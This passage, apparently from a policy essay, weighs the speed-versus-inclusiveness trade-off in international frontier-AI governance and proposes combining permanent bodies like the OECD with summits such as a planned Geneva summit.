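No arrangement does well on all three. The fastest ones rely on a small group or on voluntary promises, while the UN, which includes the most countries, took almost two years to hold its first Global Dialogue. Cihon and colleagues described this trade-off. Frontier AI, however, has only a few leading producers, so an agreement between two governments could cover many of the most capable models, which would be impossible for greenhouse gases.

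The designs can also be combined. Permanent bodies have the best record of staying focused on frontier risk, because their staff keep working on it when a new country hosts the summit. They need someone to act on their findings, and a summit can do so by giving the OECD or a UN agency a task based on them. For instance, the scientific report could identify a dangerous ability that developers keep finding in their models, and leaders could then ask the institutes to agree on a test for it.

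This combination would still depend on the host. Switzerland has until June 2027 to decide whether the Geneva summit will ask any organisation for a specific piece of work on dangerous models. The UN will have held its second Global Dialogue by then.
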